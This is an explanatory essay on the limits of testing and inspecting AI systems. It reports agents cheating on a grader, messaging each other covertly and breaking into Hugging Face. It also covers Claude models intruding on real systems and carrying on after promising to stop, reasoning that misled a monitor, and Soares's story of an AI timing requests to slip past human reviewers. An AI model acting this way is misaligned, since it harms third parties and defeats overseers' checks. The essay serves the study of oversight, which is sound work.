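Jacob Hilton's 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* uses the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If one in a billion of today's prompts gives that year, an estimate of one in a billion for the chance of misbehaviour would be exactly right, but the model would still misbehave throughout 2032. An inspector could ask about 2032 specifically, but as with the sleeper agents, they would have to think of the year first.

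Wu and Hilton's answer is to use a distribution wide enough to include the situations that might arise later. If a share *w* of the distribution consists of situations of some kind, and the overall chance of failure is *p*, then

chance of failure in those situations ≤ *p* / *w*.

An inspector who knows *p* can therefore put an upper bound on the risk in an unprecedented situation without identifying that situation. But a distribution broad enough to cover every situation gives very little weight to each. Suppose that prompts in which the system actually controls a national power grid make up one in a trillion. To show that it would fail in fewer than 1% of them, the inspector would need to establish that *p* is below 10⁻¹⁴, a hundred thousand times smaller than the rarest outputs Wu and Hilton tried to estimate. The inspector would also need to know that *w* is at least one in a trillion,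 which requires being able to describe the situation in order to count how often it occurs.

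## Frontier models in tests and in real systems, 2025–2026

Nobody can yet calculate how often an AI would fail if it controlled a power grid, but testers may be able to find out by putting it in charge of a simulated grid that it believes is real. This should work much better with an AI than with a person. An employer could hire an actor to offer the deputy head of the engineering firm a rescue in return for a doctored safety report, but only once, because she would soon hear that it had been a test. Testers can put fresh copies of an AI through the same scene thousands of times, and no copy remembers what happened to the others.

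There is also a good theoretical reason to trust such tests if the simulation is convincing. A model responds based only on its weights and its input, so it would respond to a simulated grid as it would to a real one if both sent it the same input.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it, and recent models often voice this suspicion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

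Suppose a model says it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 test runs and behaves well in all of them. If the suspicion doesn't affect its behavior, testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time in such situations. If the suspicion might affect its behavior, testers can rely only on the other 40 runs, which support an upper limit of about 7% at the same confidence level. Even that limit may be too low, because the model may have suspected a test in some of those 40 runs without saying so.

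### Suppressing the suspicion

Testers can make their scenes more realistic, or they can leave a scene as it is and change how the model represents it. To do the latter, researchers find a direction *d* in the activations much as Anthropic did for its sleeper-agent probe, this time by comparing prompts that look like tests with prompts that look like real use. While the model takes the test, they subtract some multiple *c* of this direction from its activations:

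*a*′ = *a* − *c* × *d*

If *d* captures the suspicion of being in a test, the model should now act more as it would in real use.

Anthropic tried this kind of intervention for the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report it published with the model in 2025. In automated audits, the model had said it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations, and it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed internal representations linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests. So its good results had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

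This leaves open whether a model treated in this way acts as it would outside a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (October 2025), Hua and colleagues built a model whose behavior outside tests they already knew. They trained it on documents saying that it adds type hints, a harmless kind of annotation, to its Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use, and that a particular cue always indicates an evaluation. Further training strengthened the habit. Subtracting a suitable direction then made the model write code as it did in ordinary use, even with the cue present. Hua and colleagues had computed the direction from the model as it was before this training, so they did not need to know how the network would represent the habit.

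That result is encouraging, but the habit was planted and had nothing to do with harm. A direction found by comparing prompts may also represent more than suspicion of a test. If it includes general wariness, for instance, removing it may cause misbehavior by making the model careless. A model that no longer suspects a test also does not necessarily believe that it runs a power grid.

These experiments also address only the danger that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, but in the summer of 2026 it became clear that a model may also behave worse when it suspects one.

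### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and data. An agent here is a model that works on a task by itself over many steps. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

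Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and soon worked out how to calculate the secret strings. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a string obtained like that. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the strings.

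An inspector who had read an agent's aim on the first day would have found that it was to pass its task. Most of the agents still had this aim when they joined the attack. In an AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

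Their situation had changed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days, and had meant to isolate them from one another. Agents with impossible tasks found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 active on the board while the attack was accelerating, over 90% joined.

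The presence of other agents also led to behavior that would have been hard to predict from the original instructions. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing so that the others could learn about the scorer. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain this behavior, but the investigators did not look into it.

Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were joining the attack, so "We should continue." At least one refused to take part. Others kept to limits that an outsider might not have expected. Around the time two agents were attacking Hugging Face, one of them considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to some data. The other objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people), and the first dropped the idea.

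OpenAI had seen some of this behaviour before. By its own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. In late June, agents gained administrator access to an internal system and left messages for one another there. OpenAI paused some evaluations, wiped the messages and restarted the experiments on 7 July. Someone who knew all this could have predicted that agents would find each other again and try to cheat, but would have needed a further inference to predict an attack on another company.

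The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in different circumstances. They also couldn't question the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they had a very detailed record of what the agents did in one set of circumstances but could not test them in others.

### Four intrusions by Claude models

Anthropic was able to test its models in other circumstances after similar incidents with them. On 30 July, it reported three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth, and in September it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

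All four incidents began as exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated party's system. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried eight times to give up, and then entered a third party's machine.

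The models pursued the flag throughout, and Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise and no attempt to conceal anything. The exercise had no intended solution within its limits, and its surroundings gave mixed signs of being simulated and real. Anthropic had never tested this combination. It blames recklessness and biased reasoning. Earlier system cards had described milder cases of both, but Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

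This can also happen when a test isn't misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate British test in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took unauthorised actions there.

In July, Anthropic concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. But when researchers showed fresh copies each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged about 1% of it to be real. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when researchers described their question as private, compared with 13% when they didn't.

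### Changing the evidence and watching again

The researchers then replayed the incidents from chosen points, changing what the model saw. This is the closest anyone has come to testing what these agents would have done in slightly different circumstances. The table shows how often each model carried on. The figure for Opus 4.7 includes replays in which it only read pages or data on the real company's system.

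| Model | What the researchers changed | Carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stated plainly that the host was on the public internet | 0% |
| Internal model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Internal model | Began its reasoning with a claim that all was simulated | 100% |
| Internal model | Began its reasoning with a statement that all was real | 0% |
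| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a firmer prohibition in the user's message | 0% |

With the added signs of reality, Mythos 5 acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead as often as before. Even after the plain statement, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real and assumed that it had permission, so only evidence about permission affected it. An inspector who had learned what to look for from Opus 4.7 would have looked for the wrong thing in Mythos 5.

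A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. A model might therefore pass a test that puts it straight into a tempting situation but fail when its own earlier actions lead it there gradually.

Researchers interrupted the internal model and asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 responses, it answered that it would not. In 210 of those 225, it still carried on with its task. It usually either argued first that the target was simulated or limited what it would do.

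The answers may nevertheless have been true. The model stopped in every replay that began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, as one would expect if it had a genuine intention to leave real targets alone. But an agent acts on such an intention only when it believes the target is real, and this model was very reluctant to conclude that. Fresh copies read 66% of the evidence from its main period of doubt as signs of reality, whereas the model itself had read only 31% that way. When researchers replayed that period, the model concluded three times out of four that it was in a simulation. An inspector could have correctly established that the intention was sincere and still been wrong about what the model would do.

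The model's reluctance seems to have come from its drive to finish the task. The researchers replayed the exercise and gave the model an approved way to abandon it without penalty. The model took that option in every replay that started shortly after its target went down, but in only 40% of those that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real.

### What the internals added

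Anthropic also applied natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, to the records. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these, the autoencoders' descriptions indicated that something was real, though the nearby text contained no doubt about the simulation. Another tool showed that words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" were active slightly more often in sentences that described a simulation than in comparable ones (11.6% of positions against 8.2%).

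For the internal model, the autoencoders gave a stable sign of rationalisation in only 10 of the 210 responses in which the model promised to stop and didn't. They gave no reliable sign of it in responses where the model acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. Anthropic calls all this weak evidence, partly because the tools can produce false descriptions. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" may also only summarise what the model was writing. The researchers examined these internals after the intrusions, when they knew which passages mattered, so even a clear result would not have shown that the tools could have predicted the intrusions.

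A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because it classified the actions as harmless based on the model's references to a simulation. When the monitor read only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

### Newer models in a staged version

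To see how other models would behave from the start, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, none of eight released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading did so in 38% of runs.

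These differences are large, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Some of the simulated people, for example, sent messages that were written by a language model and read that way. A model that breaks into a fake company because it can tell the company is fake may leave real companies alone, or it may mistake a real company for a fake one as readily as Mythos 5 did. The exercise can't distinguish between these possibilities unless it is realistic enough for a careful model to believe it is real.

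Anthropic adds that the rates are probably higher than a fixed set-up would produce, because its automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. It also doesn't know how often impossible tasks with unclear permissions come up in ordinary use. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

### Real power and more capable successors

A perfectly convincing simulation would show what a model does when it believes it has power. In the actual incident, Mythos 5 had power over other people's systems while writing that everything around it was simulated. If testers had convinced it that it was on the real internet, it might have stopped, as it mostly did when researchers told it plainly that it was. The testers would then have learned little about the incident.

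Having real power also changes what a system encounters afterwards. A system that ran a grid would receive reports of real blackouts, and engineers, rivals and other AI systems would respond to what it did. Its designers might have anticipated few of these responses, just as OpenAI had not intended its agents to meet. The system might also revise its views by thinking for longer about its position. To reproduce all this, testers would have to simulate much of the world for thousands of steps. Anthropic expects that models' actions may at some point become too sophisticated for its evaluations to simulate realistically.

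Tests of one model are weaker evidence about a more capable successor with different weights than about the same model in a new setting. Anthropic later scored its models for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, its successor Mythos 5 about 4, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Anyone who expected each model to score like its predecessor would have underestimated biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and overestimated it in Mythos 5.1.

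Part of the reason was a choice about training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that teach a model to accept failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle and one without them. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable. The company now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. Its tests had detected a difference, but nobody could tell from them how much it would matter.

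Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that the expected harm from severe misalignment appearing only in certain contexts was low. It listed limits of this argument, including the possibility that such misalignment is harder to find, or evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes, and that a model's propensities might change suddenly with scale.

In October, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident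 that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

A model's limited capability can be a sound reason to keep using it, but it is almost no evidence of how the model would use greater power, and the argument has to be made again for every successor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training another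 model in August or September. So when the October review appeared, its main reason for reassurance applied to a model that was no longer Anthropic's newest.

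## An AI that would deceive without ever having planned to

Developers who want an honest AI could train it until its internals show no sign of a plan to deceive anyone. *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk non-profit, argues that such training could appear to work and still leave an AI that would later deceive people. The AI would not have planned the deception, much as Truman may not have planned to go to war in Korea.

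### The delayed experiments

The AI in Soares's story is designing something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell. It sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory, where people carry them out. Its developers have trained it not to deceive, so it blocks any of its own thoughts that look like the start of a deception, including thoughts about how the human operators review its work.

One day the AI prepares an unusually long set of instructions. It checks them by drastically simplifying the plan and looking for flaws in the simple version, a method that has recently worked well. It notices that longer instructions have led to disproportionately longer delays. Extrapolating, it estimates a more than 1% chance that this set will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

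The delays happen because operators read long instructions and decide whether to reject them. The AI remembers no rejections, because its developers followed earlier research on interruptible AI and kept them out of its memory. It therefore mistakes a routine check for a possible disaster, which its training has taught it to avoid.

The AI tries to shorten the instructions, but that would mean dropping valuable experiments. It then studies past delays and finds that they depend on how novel the instructions are and on the sort of questions the operators were asking that day. The obvious next step is to think about the operators, but the block prevents that.

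Another part of the AI detects that this work has stalled and restarts it, but it stalls again. The AI then translates the problem into an abstract network of points and weighted connections with a goal state, like those it uses for strategy games. Some points stand for operators, and some weights stand for how carefully those operators tend to check. The block has never operated on such networks, and extending it to them might make the AI worse at strategy games. A brute-force search finds the solution of waiting for a particular weekday and sending about a dozen much shorter requests first.

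The AI has now found a way to get its instructions past the people meant to check them, using only general methods that its developers would want it to have. Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real systems to reason in stranger ways, but thinks that any other useful set of methods would also have some weakness.

### The argument without the biology

Soares's argument can be set out like this:

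1. The AI is good at finding and using facts that help it reach its goals.
2. In its situation, deceiving the operators would help it reach some of them.
3. Training has taught it to avoid thoughts that look deceptive, but deceiving the operators would still help it.
4. General problem-solving methods can combine to exploit this advantage without producing any thought that looks deceptive.
5. Developers cannot train those methods away without crippling the AI.

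Therefore, an AI that has never had a recognisably deceptive thought may still come to deceive people as it becomes more capable.

Whether deception would help depends on both the AI and its surroundings. If the operators approved long instructions immediately, an AI with the same weights would have no delay to avoid by deceiving them. An inspector who had only a record of the AI's thoughts could therefore miss the danger, and would also need to know what in its surroundings made deception useful.

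Some kinds of inspection could still reveal the disposition to deceive. The AI's weights already determine how it would respond to a slow laboratory, and someone who ran it in a realistic copy of that laboratory might see it deceive. Soares's argument counts against inferring the AI's future honesty from the thoughts it has had so far.

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, a later essay on the same problem, gives a real example of misleading behaviour that involved no thought. Around 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Eventually organisms evolved that stopped replicating in the test environment and resumed after leaving it. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, organisms evolved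 that sped up their replication at random, so some passed the test.

These organisms, which had no thoughts to inspect, came to mislead Ofria over many generations of selection, whereas Soares's AI arrives at deception in one piece of reasoning. The essay suggests that an AI in long use could do something in between, trying one strategy after another and keeping those that worked, including some that worked because they misled people.

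### Watching every step

Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication in the main environment and eliminating, in real time, any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors. The equivalent for AI would be to shut a system down when it starts to do something dangerous. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* doubts this would be enough, because people might notice the danger too late to stop it and cannot work out the long-term effects of every action a more intelligent system takes.

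The operators in Soares's story could have protected themselves fairly simply, by reading every long set of instructions with the same care, whatever day it arrived and whatever came before it. Readers of the essay also proposed showing the AI its finished plan and checking whether it recognises the plan as deceptive. This check would not depend on how the AI had arrived at the plan. The story gives this some support, because when the AI translates its solution back into ordinary terms, it finds that it had all the necessary knowledge. But the developers would have to make sure that the AI hadn't learned to write plans that fool the check.

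Soares accepts that people might stop an AI from ever combining its methods in a deceptive way. They would probably have to control which subjects it thinks about, get a warning whenever a new combination of methods sharply raised its expected chance of success, and have many competent people review each such combination. Watching every step could therefore be enough, but it would require a far better understanding of the AI than filtering out openly deceptive thoughts would. Soares's other solution is to build an AI whose goals deception would not serve. Such an AI could freely consider deceiving people and would always conclude that it shouldn't.

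### Whether the AI has to be unusually single-minded

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, thought that most people who want honest AI would train it to report its internal states faithfully rather than rely on punishing deception. Soares replied that some researchers at major companies did seem to think punishment might be enough. Training an AI to report on itself could fail in a similar way, because it might understand its internal states but not care about reporting them. Xu also asked why the AI would get around its blocks in such an exotic way when a more mundane one might work, and Soares conceded that this was a fair question.

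Other readers objected that the AI in the story applies all its intelligence to its experiments but has only a set of blocks to keep it honest. If it wanted to be honest as much as it wanted results, it would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead people and change those plans. One reply was that such an AI would eventually notice that honesty got in the way of its experiments and give up honesty. But the experiments also get in the way of honesty, so it might equally give up some of them.

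A simple model shows that an agent can keep both aims. Suppose it divides one unit of effort between experiments, *A*, and honesty, *B*, and wants to maximise

log *A* + log *B*, where *A* + *B* = 1.

The best choice is *A* = *B* = 0.5, and the total falls without limit as either share approaches zero, so this agent has no reason to get rid of either aim. An agent maximising *A* + 0.1*B* would put all its effort into experiments. Whether honesty survives reflection therefore depends on how the agent values it.

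Defenders of Soares's argument doubt that training would produce the balanced agent. An experiment is a concrete goal, while deception covers a huge, poorly defined range of behavior, so punishing examples of it may teach only a set of reflexes. Models did learn to write poetry, which is also hard to define. But a slightly wrong idea of deception, unlike a slightly wrong idea of poetry, could do harm by leaving gaps that a capable AI would find.

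Soares's argument assumes an AI that pursues some goal more strongly or more intelligently than it pursues honesty. It does not show that every capable AI would be like this. At least one of the Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 carried on with its task after promising to leave real targets alone, which is some evidence that present training can produce a similar imbalance.

### A log of thoughts

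Chalmers is much more hopeful about inspection. He proposes a "thought logging" system that would record as many of an AI's beliefs, goals and other such attitudes as possible over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confident judgement that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. Ideally, it would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it.

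Chalmers calls an AI's active attitudes occurrent and its dormant ones dispositional. Someone who believes Paris is the capital of France still believes it while asleep, so the belief is dispositional. A judgement someone is actively making, such as that France has won more medals than Australia, is occurrent.

No log could hold all of an AI's attitudes, because an AI that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, and the list would be infinite. Chalmers suggests limiting the log to occurrent attitudes, choosing the most significant attitudes, or searching for all that meet some criterion. A log could therefore include some dispositional attitudes, including stored plans such as the deputy's intention to close the Leeds office.

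But a dispositional attitude is different from a disposition to act. Soares's AI has no stored belief or goal about deceiving its operators. Chalmers makes a related point about a feature researchers found in a language model that is active when the model flatters someone. He suggests that flattery seems more like a behavioural disposition or character trait than a concept, and that a system could flatter people without having the concept.

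A log of Soares's AI just before it sent the long instructions might look like this:

- Goal: get the results of these experiments.
- Judgement: longer instructions lead to longer delays.
- Goal: avoid a delay.
- Judgement (90% confident): the path through points 3, 8 and 5 reaches the goal state.
- Action: wait until Thursday.

None of these entries mentions operators or deception, though a better log might. Chalmers discusses theories on which an internal state represents whatever it reliably carries information about, or whatever the system uses it to deal with. If point 3 carries information about a particular operator, the log could include the operator's name, and a reader might then see what the path was for. That warning would be valuable, but it would appear only once the AI was already working on the trick, and not in the previous month's log.

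Chalmers argues that AI systems are easier to interpret than people because we can have almost complete knowledge of their algorithms, and so can know exactly what a system is doing and "what it would do under various different conditions". This is true of any condition that someone can specify and run, which is a real advantage over studying a foreign cabinet. But someone still has to think of the slow laboratory and reproduce it in enough detail. Chalmers claims only that this knowledge gives researchers a head start, and accepts that a sophisticated AI could find many ways to evade a log.

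The log would also have to describe the AI's goals in enough detail, and Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is one correct description. They start from a definition on which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. A mouse that keeps moving through a maze towards some cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and its behaviour fits all three goals. If the maze contains no cheese, even random wandering fits the goal of getting cheese, since nothing else the mouse could do would work better. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well an observer's formal model fits the system. In their view, it is also hard to tell a goal from a more detailed version of it by probing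 activations.

Soares's AI might have the goal of getting its results, or of getting them with the operators' approval. Every experiment the operators have approved so far fits both descriptions, but the two imply different conduct once seeking approval would hinder getting results. What the AI would do then does not depend on which description an observer prefers. Rajcic and Søgaard give good reason to distrust a report that an AI "has goal *G*", but inspectors can still predict its conduct and test those predictions.

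### When the system changes

Even an accurate prediction about an AI may be out of date by the time it matters, because the AI's memory, weights, or view of its own habits can change.

Memory can lead a system into untried circumstances even if its weights stay the same. The toy network described earlier adds two numbers correctly until their sum passes 10. Suppose it remembers each output and uses it as *y* in the next run, while *x* is always 3:

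| Run | *x* | Remembered *y* | Output | Correct sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 11 |

The network's own earlier outputs, with no new input from outside, took it past the point where it stops adding correctly. An AI agent that keeps notes, or reads other agents' messages as the Hugging Face attackers did, can likewise end up with an input that no inspector tried.

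Leaving things out of an AI's memory can also be dangerous. Soares's developers hid past rejections from their AI so it would not learn to resist them. As a result, it had no evidence that a rejection was harmless.

Further training changes a model's weights, and even a little may be enough to change its behavior, as Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code showed. A company that kept training a model while people were using it would have to keep inspecting it.

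Gradual training can also lead to a sudden change in behavior. In Soares's story, the AI gradually gets better at translating problems into other forms by working on problems unrelated to deception. Inspectors watching this could see only a useful skill improving. The skill becomes dangerous once it is good enough to get around the block on deception, and by then the AI may need it for most of its work.

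At the end of the story, the AI starts investigating why it could not think certain thoughts directly. On reflection, it might conclude that these blocks are faults and work around them, or take them as evidence of what its developers wanted and try to be honest. The essay's readers disagreed about which was more likely. Listing the AI's attitudes to the blocks before it started investigating wouldn't settle this, because it hadn't yet noticed that the blocks existed.

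In an extreme case, the AI might decide that it is not clever enough for the task and write another AI to do it. If it didn't copy its blocks into the new system, the new system might deceive people freely. Leaving the blocks out is not deceptive in itself, so a detector for thoughts about manipulating people might miss it. Soares mentions that researchers could study how to make an AI want to pass its limitations on to its successors.

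### How much assurance to expect

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like a brain scan for AI that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced systems within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. His main worry was that extremely capable AI might arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

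Anthropic still had much to improve in 2026, when its audits failed to predict that year's intrusions. Soares's argument also complicates the comparison with a brain scan, because a scan finds a tumour that is already there, while a tendency to deceive might come from several healthy abilities and a situation that rewards using them together.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who is also optimistic about interpretability in the long run, argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. That is a fair description of a network's calculations on a fixed input, but an agent that keeps notes and deals with a laboratory is not a closed system. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts also admits that interpretability had not come close to making AI safe. When GPT-4o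 became extremely flattering, for example, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used its internals to find or fix the problem. If Potts's own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. Potts would use interpretability to support those teams and invest in it over the long term for when such tests began to fail.

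Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once thought that interpretability might be the only way to get very reliable safeguards, but gave up that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Behavioural tests have serious flaws, since a deceptive AI can say whatever its testers want to hear. But interpretability tools also miss things and make errors, even when the AI isn't trying to hide anything. Nanda thinks neither approach can currently make superintelligent systems highly reliable, and finds it implausible that anyone could be very confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. Nanda allows that large numbers of AI researchers might change this.

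In December 2025, Nanda wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now favoured work it could test on current ones. One example was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple changes to activations worked better than more complex methods.

Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the title of Nanda's essay suggests. Both want to use interpretability alongside other methods, and Nanda acknowledges that Amodei never explicitly called interpretability the only reliable path. They also have different standards. Nanda tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A scan that found 95% of serious problems could achieve what Amodei hopes for but fall far short of that standard.

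Nanda hopes that several imperfect methods together will miss less than any one of them. If three methods each miss a tenth of dangerous systems, and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.1³, or one in a thousand, which would just meet the 99.9% standard. But if all three miss the same systems, they still miss one in ten. Soares's AI could cause several methods to fail together, because in a test where long instructions caused no delays, it would behave honestly and the log of its thoughts would show no deception.
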